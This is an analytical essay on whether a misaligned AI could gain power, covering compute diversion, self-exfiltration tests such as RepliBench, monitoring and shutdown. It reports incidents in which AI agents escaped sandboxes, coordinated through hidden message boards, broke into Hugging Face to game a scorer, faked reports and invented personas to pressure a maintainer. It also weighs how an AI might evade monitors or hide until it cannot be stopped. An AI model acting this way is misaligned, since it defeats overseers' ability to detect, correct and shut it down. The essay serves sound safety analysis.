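In the hospital and wallet cases, the models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, which would have been useful evidence to anyone who read it at the time. An automated grader, a second model that scores the first one's work, saw the hospital task and marked some of the answers correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says that a scoring program that misses cheating ends up rewarding it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Graders can also misbehave. In the most recent case, from 6 October, one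 tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation, improving its grading and extending its monitoring to all of that activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time monitor. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut the delay for such incidents from months to seconds.

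In the four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found that the models never departed from the exercises they had been given and did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. These incidents should therefore not be read as failed takeovers. But in a follow-up test, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

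The incidents support a narrower claim, that models have had the opportunity to act on outside systems. The models did so from the computers their developers had given them, without extra hardware, and the developers often took months to find out. Those models made little or no effort to avoid detection. A model that tried to hide might go unnoticed for longer, although the companies have since improved their monitoring.

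### Would anyone miss the capacity?

A misaligned AI might want to run extra copies of itself on its developer's chips, which have some spare capacity. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

That does not mean 20–40% of the chips are free, because a broken machine draws no power and does no work, and a chip waiting for data may draw less than its maximum while still busy. The figure is more useful for judging whether anyone could detect a diversion from electricity use. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e and a capacity of 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 1% of OpenAI's December 2025 inference fleet, or 8,700 H100e, would draw about 7 megawatts. A site the size of Colossus 2 running at 80% of capacity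 would have 189 megawatts to spare, so the extra load would be very hard to detect from outside.

People inside the company have more reason to notice missing compute. Chips are scarce, and when researchers are waiting for machines, someone is likely to ask who is using them. Developers also pay for their compute. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, and 1% of that is $500 million. Someone would very probably ask about a sum that large if it went missing from the accounts for a whole year.

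Theft of smaller amounts can go unnoticed, at least for a while. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 a thief stole one of its access keys for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff missed it partly because they regularly ran very large evaluations and were used to seeing meaningless error messages. Their usage dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that had hit the provider's limits. And because the AI company had donated the credits, there was no bill to check and no spending cap.

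This thief was a human outsider, and METR is a small organisation that had no financial reason to watch its usage closely, so the case may be weak evidence about a large developer. It still gives a sense of scale. The theft came to about $1,200 an hour, or 0.02% of what OpenAI expected to spend. The same share of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 would have been roughly 350 H100e, enough for about 5,000 AI workers by Epoch AI's median conversion, though possibly only a few hundred. A diversion small enough to be mistaken for normal variation in usage could therefore support a sizeable team, but far fewer workers than the millions that make the first premise sound so alarming.

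A misaligned AI may not need to divert computing power, though. Suppose a company asks a model to design an experiment, write some training code or review another model's work, and the model does the job in a way that also serves its own goals, for example by overlooking a certain kind of fault. The company's records would show the expected job, on the expected chips, at about the expected cost. Anthropic's real-time monitor looks for attempts to break out or reach the internet, and this model would do neither.

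For an AI in this position, the share of important work that people give it matters more than the amount of compute it can steal. A model reviewing safety research could do far more harm than one fixing the company's website. But the AI can only do what its tasks allow, it has to do them well enough to keep getting them, and any colleague or rival model that checks the results may find a fault it introduced. Planning beyond what the task needs would also take extra tokens, and much of a model's planning currently appears in written reasoning that people can read.

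### The company owns the switch

The main argument against this route is that the developer can turn the AI off. It knows which machines the model runs on, and it can stop the model, cancel its permissions or go back to an earlier version without anyone else's agreement. The AI is safe from shutdown only as long as nobody suspects it. That is a serious weakness in any plan that takes years, because the developer would need to catch the AI only once in that time.

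But suspicion has to be strong enough to make people act. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted internet access and added monitoring, and both kept using their models. That was a proportionate response to faults that did little damage, but it shows that a model can do something plainly unauthorised and stay in service. If early signs of a more serious problem looked like another such incident, the company might respond the same way.

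Turning off a model also becomes more disruptive as the company comes to depend on it. If Anthropic had stopped using Claude to lead research in February 2026, it would have lost under 1% of its research leadership. By August it would have lost about a quarter, while its competitors carried on. A company that was sure its model was scheming would presumably accept that loss. One with an ambiguous transcript and a divided staff might prefer to investigate first, with the model still running. The company could limit the disruption by keeping an older, trusted but less capable model ready to take over.

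Switching the AI off also doesn't undo work it has already finished. If a model had planted flaws in the company's software or influenced the training of its successor, those changes would remain, and people would have to find them. This is the most worrying part of the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, but also the hardest for the AI to carry out, because the changes would have to survive testing and later training.

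An AI that stayed on its developer's machines would have to finish whatever it was doing before anyone became suspicious enough to stop it, or leave behind something that could continue without it. Its other option would be to get a copy of itself onto computers that its developer could not shut down.

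## Could an escaped AI run on rented or hijacked computers?

An AI that copied its weights to someone else's computers to avoid being shut down would also lose its developer's support. It would have to find chips to rent or hijack, and keep its copies running when machines failed or their owners became suspicious.

### Ways to run elsewhere

The chips have to hold the whole model in memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model, the size of the top openly published models, needs at least 13 H100s, which means two standard eight-chip servers. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 125 H100s, plus memory for the record of each task.

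An AI could rent servers from a cloud provider under a false identity, perhaps with help from people it had paid or deceived. It would need a steady income, and the provider could close the account at any time.

Hijacked computers cost no rent, but AI servers are expensive and usually busy, so their owners are likely to notice when their own work slows down. Home computers are more numerous and less closely watched, but a good gaming card has only 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need more than 30 such cards, which would have to pass data to one another over home internet connections for every token. That would be very slow, so hijacked home computers would suit a small model much better than a leading one.

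An AI could also work through a company's paid service without having a copy of its weights. *But have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how only the program that sends requests to the model and acts on its answers would have to escape. That program would need money or stolen login details. The provider would supply the chips, electricity and maintenance, but it could also read the requests, ban the account or withdraw the model. The thief who spent METR's credits for three weeks had this kind of access.

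### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for self-replication. It divides self-replication into four capabilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping it there without people regaining control. Its 20 types of task include signing up for a cloud account, copying weights past security measures of various strengths, and installing a copy of the AI that can install another. AISI ran the tests in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

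AISI tested seven leading models of the time. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true for only nine of the 20 types. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and making cryptocurrency payments. They all failed a simple identity check, which required them to fake an ID and a matching selfie, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures had little to do with ability, such as when models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

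AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 types of task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weakest at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Those models are now more than a year old. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. This trend is most relevant to stealing weights and hijacking machines, and less relevant to whether an AI could keep copies running for a year while people searched for them.

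AISI points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. A real escape requires every step to work in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would get through all four 13% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would do so 66% of the time. Retrying would improve those odds, but each failure might alert somebody.

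### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents could install software from an internal store, which was connected to the internet. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had begun leaving one another messages in the names of the store's folders, and had used flaws in the store to get online. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

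The agents eventually did so on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got back online and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

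Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their answers. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would show how that program worked. OpenAI says that its scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

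The intrusion makes the RepliBench results look dated in one respect. Agents found previously unknown flaws in real software, got past the security of two technology companies and divided the work among hundreds of copies. An AI that can do this could probably hijack at least some less protected computers.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence that an AI could survive on its own. The agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the models themselves ran on computers that OpenAI provided. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) says that the models used four accounts on other services during the intrusion, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted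 the research model that was mainly responsible, which it could do because it still controlled the weights.

OpenAI's account mentions no copying of weights. Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought theft of the weights was unlikely, because AI companies normally keep them on different machines from the ones that run an agent's commands, and limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take about 12 days. The post that started the discussion argues that OpenAI should still have to show that no copy got out. That seems fair, since the agents had broken into OpenAI's internal systems and the company took so long to notice.

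An agent's project can outlast the agent that began it, at least while people keep starting new agents. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, during training. OpenAI accidentally erased it in early July while repairing the software store, and a new one appeared almost as soon as testing resumed. Something similar happened later that month in AISI tests that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. It also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI shut everything down within an hour of its first alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

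Getting money was also difficult. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how a Claude agent in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents needed a phone number to open an account. The agent tried and failed to get money for one, then found a free email service that let it register another way. A different model had paid with cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet in June, so models can sometimes get small sums, but renting thousands of chips would take far more.

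### What a rented workforce would cost

Rental prices vary by provider and contract length. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, one H100 costs $26,280 a year to rent. The table uses that price, Epoch AI's median of 15 workers per H100e, and the lower estimate of one to seven workers per H100e for long tasks. The last row shows 5% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

| H100s rented | Cost per year | Workers (median) | Workers on long tasks |
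|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $26 million | 15,000 | 1,000–7,000 |
| 10,000 | $263 million | 150,000 | 10,000–70,000 |
| 1 million | $26 billion | 15 million | 1–7 million |

At $2 an hour, the costs would be a third lower. The numbers of workers are much less certain.

To support itself, such a workforce would need an advantage over legitimate sellers of AI work, such as a better model or a willingness to commit crimes. Each worker would have to earn only $1,750 a year to cover the rent with 15 workers per chip, or about $26,000 with one. But anybody can rent the same chips and sell similar work, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the model. Money from crime would cover the rent only while nobody traced it, and $263 million a year would be hard to hide.

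### Could it keep up with its developer?

Jan Leike's rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. He argues, in passages quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, that once a model is running elsewhere, its developer has to ask somebody else to switch it off, and that person may not answer or cooperate. An escape is also probably irreversible, because copies are easy to make and people would have to find every one.

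Leike nevertheless expects an escaped model to lose influence over time. To stay at the frontier of AI, it would have to train better models, which takes very many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill, its former developer could use the same kind of model to make faster progress with far more chips, provided the developer could align the results. Training itself further would raise the same alignment problem as training a successor. Leike thinks the escaped model would more likely settle into a business that paid its cloud bills, quite possibly a criminal one. It could do a lot of harm there without causing a catastrophe.

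The part of this argument about chips is well supported. It would take 10,000 H100s, running at 20–30% of their theoretical peak, roughly three to four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and they could do nothing else during that time. OpenAI alone was using 174 times as many H100 equivalents in December 2025.

The part about skill is less certain now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. An escaped AI also doesn't have to train every model it uses. It could download openly published models, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put four to eight months behind the best private ones in 2025, or buy access to newer ones. Even if these models didn't share its goals, it could give them ordinary work, as companies do. Leike's argument still makes it unlikely that an escaped AI would overtake its developer, but it may not need to do that to cause harm.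 An AI that could already do serious damage when it escaped could still do it six months later, unless people had used the time to improve their defences.

### Could people shut it down?

Safety researchers have debated this online under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". Sceptics think that renting computers and running copies on them takes little skill, and expect the real danger to come from AIs with expert or superhuman hacking skills. They also argue that a larger workforce is easier to detect. Even if governments could not stop an AI from earning money through crime, they could make it hard to spend that money on chips. If developers agreed to slow down, an escaped AI could catch up more easily, but governments could presumably also agree to restrict its access to compute.

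Others reply that many chips are untracked, and that an AI could split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate groups. Governments have often failed to wipe out insurgencies and criminal hacking networks, even with great effort. On this view, an AI of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate. Its presence could also make a slowdown in AI development harder to sustain, because developers would worry about falling behind an AI that nobody controlled.

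The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The main defender of the second view accepts that the world could shut such AIs out of most chips, and that their position would worsen as governments tightened control of new chips. This defender does not expect them to get even 5% of all chips, and does not claim that replication alone would allow a takeover.

Ownership of AI compute supports both parts of that position. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an AI that rented tens of thousands of chips would probably depend on one of them, directly or through a reseller. That company could cut it off within hours of finding out. The other 29% was about 5.8 million H100e. Large companies also own much of that, but 10,000 H100e would be less than 0.2% of it, and searching thousands of smaller owners in many countries would take a long time.

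Small groups would still have to avoid being found. Suppose an AI had 100 groups of 100 chips each, and people found and shut down a tenth of the remaining groups every month. Without replacements, 28 would be left after a year. To keep 100 running, the AI would have to set up about ten new groups a month, and each would give a provider or a bank another chance to notice something odd. The groups would also run the same model and might well make the same mistakes, so investigators who learned to recognise one could find many others quickly.

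A misaligned AI could therefore run at a much larger scale by staying on its developer's computers. One per cent of OpenAI's inference fleet in December 2025 had nearly as much compute as $263 million a year would rent, and OpenAI was paying for it. An escaped AI would have to steal any additional chips or earn the money to pay for them. Its advantage is that no single company could shut it down with one decision, though it would have to keep replacing the machines it lost.

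An AI might try to combine the two, doing its work inside the company and keeping a copy outside in case it was discovered. The outside copy could run on two eight-chip servers, which would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per chip per hour, less than the thief took from METR in three weeks. Storing the weights without running them would cost almost nothing, but that copy could do nothing until a person or another AI started it.

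## How could people lose control without anything new being built?

A million unsupervised copies of an AI would still produce only text, code and commands, which have no effect until people or machines act on them. To gain decisive power, a misaligned AI would have to direct enough of those people and machines to get its way, and keep directing them when people tried to stop it. The third premise was that it could do this without building anything, by using existing workers, companies, armies and equipment.

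### Power through an internet connection

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the source of the estimate of 300 million copies, argues that AIs might not need bodies to defeat humanity. It compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks we would be right to worry about those people, and that we should worry about AIs in the same position. Even if they were no cleverer than people, the AIs could earn money from trading or research, break into computers, and recruit human allies through promises, deception or threats. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only people doing business.

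The comparison assumes that the AIs can do anything a person can do remotely. Current models cannot, as Epoch AI's staff found when they tried several on their own jobs.

The argument also assumes that there are enough AIs to rival humanity. The 127,000 AI workers that 1% of OpenAI's inference fleet might support would be only one for every 40,000 people of working age. At the same rate, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could support around 750 million. But those AIs would be a rival population only if nearly every copy of every company's model took the same side, including the copies that people were using to defend themselves. Karnofsky thinks there is a reasonable chance that different AIs would share goals, because companies develop them in similar ways. The assumption that they would take the same side still seems the weakest part of the argument. If even one leading company's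 models stayed loyal, they could help people find and resist the others.

In the main scenario of Karnofsky's essay, the AIs need one or more "headquarters" that people cannot shut down, where they might build robots and military equipment. In other versions, they take over or disable equipment that people already own, and only those versions support the third premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an AI's ability than on how many copies of it are running. If Anyone Builds It argues that humans built an industrial civilisation from nothing, so a superintelligent AI that started with our industry would not find it especially hard to build its own. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed ours. They don't expect the number of copies to be a limit either, because once an AI was clever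 enough to take over with a million copies, companies would soon be running that many.

This argument assumes an AI that is far more capable than any person and could direct machines and laboratories while people still owned them and worked in them. The comparison with early humans shows that bootstrapping is possible, but our ancestors took many thousands of years to do it, and nobody was trying to stop them. The argument is more convincing about the start of a takeover, when an AI could use other people's equipment, than about how quickly it could replace that equipment.

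### Successor models

An AI could use existing assets, such as its developer's process for training and releasing models. If it passed its goals on to the next model, the company would install that model on its servers and customers would switch to it by choice. The AI's influence would then extend as far as the company's business, without anyone building or stealing a computer.

Developers consider this possible. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined eight ways sabotage by a model could lead to a later catastrophe. They include holding back on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, hiding flaws in code for later misaligned models to use, and sabotaging decisions inside major governments. Only one, self-exfiltration, involves moving to other computers, and none requires the model to build anything. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment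 Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company has since released more capable models.

However, a successor that inherited a misaligned goal would be dangerous only if people then put it in a position of power.

### Institutions that depend on AI

People might lose control by handing work over to AI systems to save money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, most governments rely heavily on their citizens' taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the police, institutions would have much less reason to do what people wanted.

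Each step towards losing control could look sensible. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose business to one that did not. A government that automated its administration might provide better services and reduce corruption and crime. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. If the economy was growing, people might not notice how little influence they had left.

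The assets in this case are existing offices, courts and companies, along with the authority people already accept from them. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI is plotting, so their scenario is closer to passive loss of control than to a takeover. But a misaligned AI could benefit from it, because an AI that already made most of an institution's decisions would not have to seize the institution.

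The extreme version would take a lot of new hardware. Replacing most human workers would need more chips than now exist, and replacing soldiers and police officers would need robots or drones. People would build all of this openly, for commercial or military reasons, so the construction would not reveal a takeover.

The scenario also depends on people letting it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes one in which people hand decisions over to AI systems and never challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists will lose out to those who do not. That is plausible for a company in a competitive market, but less so for a court, which can work slowly without being shut down. Armies are somewhere in between, because they have rivals but also strong reasons to keep control of their weapons.

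### People who act for the AI

An AI could also get people to act for it. Some might help knowingly, because they agreed with it, wanted its money or feared it. Others might not realise they were helping an AI, since a contractor who gets paid on time has little reason to ask whether the client is human. People can already do physical work and have vehicles, bank accounts and keys to buildings, so the AI could use these through them without building anything new.

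There is good evidence that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice, but the AIs still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did.

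The AIs' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they could provide. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, debaters who had received extra coaching were just as persuasive. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But the AIs' effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

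Persuasion is much weaker when people have not agreed to a debate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. The difference may partly reflect how seldom the subject came up, but an AI trying to stay hidden would also get few chances to argue its case.

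*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little sign of AI persuasion in real politics either. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with AI chatbots responded, and that 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

These results make it unlikely that an AI could take power by quietly changing the minds of a whole population. But it might need only a few helpers, and it could concentrate on whoever responded. At that campaign's rates, an AI that contacted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Any of the 98,300 people who did not reply could report the message. A suspicious request could get far fewer responses than a political text, or more if it came with money.

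The experiments also measured only some of the ways to influence people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A misaligned AI could use both, and could also pay or threaten people.

People who work with AI every day may be the most exposed to persuasion by it. An engineer who asks a model whether some code is safe has already chosen to read its answer, and may have no opinion of their own to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could try to persuade the people who audit it. A few wrong judgements by those auditors could matter more than a small shift in public opinion.

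### Existing industrial, financial and military systems

The remaining category is direct control of machines. Software already runs factories, moves money and controls some weapons, and an AI could take control of that software by hacking it or by being put in charge of it. Karnofsky thinks AIs might one day operate many robots and military drones as part of their ordinary work. This category also includes recommendation systems. Tadepalli's sceptical conclusion does not cover an AI that controls a whole platform and can change what its users see.

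The Hugging Face intrusion showed that AI agents can break into well-defended companies. An AI that used such access to halt payments or shut down factories would cause enormous damage, but people would still be in charge of the repairs. The AI would also have to avoid damaging the power grid and networks that kept its own copies running. To rule, it would need systems that keep obeying it while people try to retake them. Weapons that work without human approval could serve this purpose if the AI commanded enough of them. If a person had to approve each use, the AI would have to deceive or bypass that person.

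An AI's control of machines is therefore most dangerous when combined with the other routes. An AI that people trusted to run a factory or a fleet of drones would not need to break in, and one with human allies could have them delay repairs or argue against a shutdown.

### Can people just switch it off?

All these routes leave the AI running in buildings that people own and staff. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Their largest data centres are too big to hide and depend on electricity, cooling and technicians. People who wanted to stop the AI could cut the power without having to outwit it or understand its plans. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them".

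A case from June 2026 supports this view. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. It did so even though the government had not explained its security concern in detail and Anthropic argued that the weaknesses it knew of were minor. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

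So a government can take a leading AI out of public use within hours, even if the company disagrees and the reasons are vague. But this case was easy because the models did nothing to resist, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the order restricted who could use the two models without requiring anyone to turn off chips or delete weights.

One reply to the objection is that **nobody would know there was a reason** to switch the AI off. This assumes that the AI can hide its actions from both people and monitoring systems. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught about half of the malicious behaviour overall. If an AI had to take five harmful actions, each with an independent 50% chance of discovery, it would get through all five only about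 3% of the time. But the chances in the test were not independent, since the monitoring kept missing the same 20 attacks. An AI would probably be caught unless it could tell which kinds of action went unnoticed and keep using those.

People might see an attack without realizing that an AI was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or somebody else. Officials who blamed China might well want to keep their own AI systems running.

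Another reply is that **dependence would make a shutdown too harmful**. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on an AI, switching it off would do immediate harm, while the danger it posed might still be in dispute. People who stood to lose from a shutdown would have good reason to oppose it. This assumes that institutions have already handed a great deal of work to the AI and kept no substitute. The June order suggests that they had not become that dependent on those two models, although they could become so on later ones. As with a developer that relies on its own model, people would hesitate most when the evidence was weak.

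The last reply is that **copies would be running in several places**. Axios notes that a powerful AI can run across many computers and systems, so unplugging one would not stop it. This reply assumes that the AI has escaped or that several organisations run it, and that people would not shut down all the copies together. Many participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so widely. But the organisers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show that an AI could achieve it.

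A coordinated shutdown would require preparation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that stop working unless they have valid authorisation. This could disable hidden chips too, but only new ones, and only if countries agreed to require the feature.

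The objection is therefore strong when people have discovered the AI and want to stop it. To take over using existing infrastructure, the AI would have to avoid discovery, or make people unwilling to act on it, until it had allies or weapons that could protect it. The third premise could still be true, but the AI would have to succeed at several difficult things in a row.

### Losing control before anything goes wrong

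A misaligned AI that depended on going unnoticed would have strong reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. It might do excellent work, and people might respond by giving it more authority. They could permanently lose control during this period, before the AI had harmed anybody.

To stop an AI, people have to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. They have lost control once these steps would take longer than the AI needs to make the response useless. Suppose an AI needed 30 days to put itself out of reach, and people needed 11 days to notice and one day to turn off the machines, which would leave them 18 days to agree. If they took 19, they would have lost control, even if every service still worked normally.

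So far, noticing a problem has taken longer than turning off the machines. Anthropic disabled two models on the day it received an order, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing in July. Axios reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause any activity that sets off a monitoring alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Faster detection delays the point of no return, as does agreeing in advance on who has the authority to order a shutdown.

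Some apparent points of no return might turn out to be reversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. It may be hard to tell at the time which of the two has happened. People would be more likely to regain control if they could run essential services without the AI and had other AI systems that did not share its goals. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, both of which have to exist before the crisis.

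AIs' dependence on people could also make their power reversible. If AIs came to rule while still needing human labour, as Cotra suggests they might, the people who ran the power plants and replaced broken chips could end that rule by refusing to work. But these workers would have to know what they were working for, and enough of them would have to stop at the same time, while AIs that might control their wages and news tried to keep them at their jobs.

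## Would an AI eventually have to build its own power plants, factories and robots?

An AI that ruled people but still relied on their labour could lose control if they went on strike. To remove that risk, it would need new machines that could do the work of power station crews, miners and chip engineers. New infrastructure seems harder to avoid here than in any other part of a takeover. But it matters a great deal how soon the AI would need those machines and who would make them.

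### What would stop working without people

Yudkowsky compared losing to a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, because the AI would depend on people. An AI that killed the crews who keep the grid running and the scattered specialists who make its chips would also end itself, which AI Impacts describes as a form of murder-suicide.

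Without people, the electricity might stop within days or weeks, but chips last about five to seven years. If the world's stock of AI chips reaches the equivalent of 50 million H100s at the end of 2026, manufacturers will have sold about 60% of it that year, and most of those chips should still work in 2031. An AI would need to replace power station crews almost immediately, but it wouldn't need chip factories until much later.

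Good robots would help an AI make chips but would not be enough. AI Impacts points out that most people have capable hands but lack the skills to make chips, and that other organisations have found chip makers' expertise hard to copy.

The argument only applies to an AI that cares about the distant future. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but thinks it would have less reason to seek power. That is reassuring but not a guarantee, since some people commit murder-suicide. A reader commented below the essay that it never considers the problems from the position of an AI trying to solve them, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions, such as stockpiling spare parts. The essay makes a good case that an AI would need people for some time, but it does not show how long.

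### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. A self-sufficient AI population would have to maintain itself and grow without any people. The AIs would use robots to repair their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. To last for centuries, they would also need to find new raw materials, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves from events such as geomagnetic storms.

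By this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have let AIs do as well as what AIs can do. If AIs could run every power station but people still did so, the AIs would not be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. This forecast assumes that AI companies, chip manufacturers and their suppliers will race to automate their own work. Cotra doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this automation by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities.

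Another post in Planned Obsolescence divides the automation of an industry into three thresholds:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines can produce anything at all without people. No major industry has reached it. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%.
- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AIs would slow an industry down more than removing the people would.
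- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people would increase output, because they only get in the way.

An AI population would become self-sufficient when its machines could replace equipment at least as fast as it wore out, a point somewhat beyond adequacy in AI production. Cotra expects AI research to pass the thresholds first, reaching adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from much less data than current ones need. After that, Cotra thinks automating AI production would mainly require putting AIs in enough places and making enough machines for them to control. The forecast is most open to challenge on this last step, because making the machines requires factories.

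### Hands, repairs and know-how

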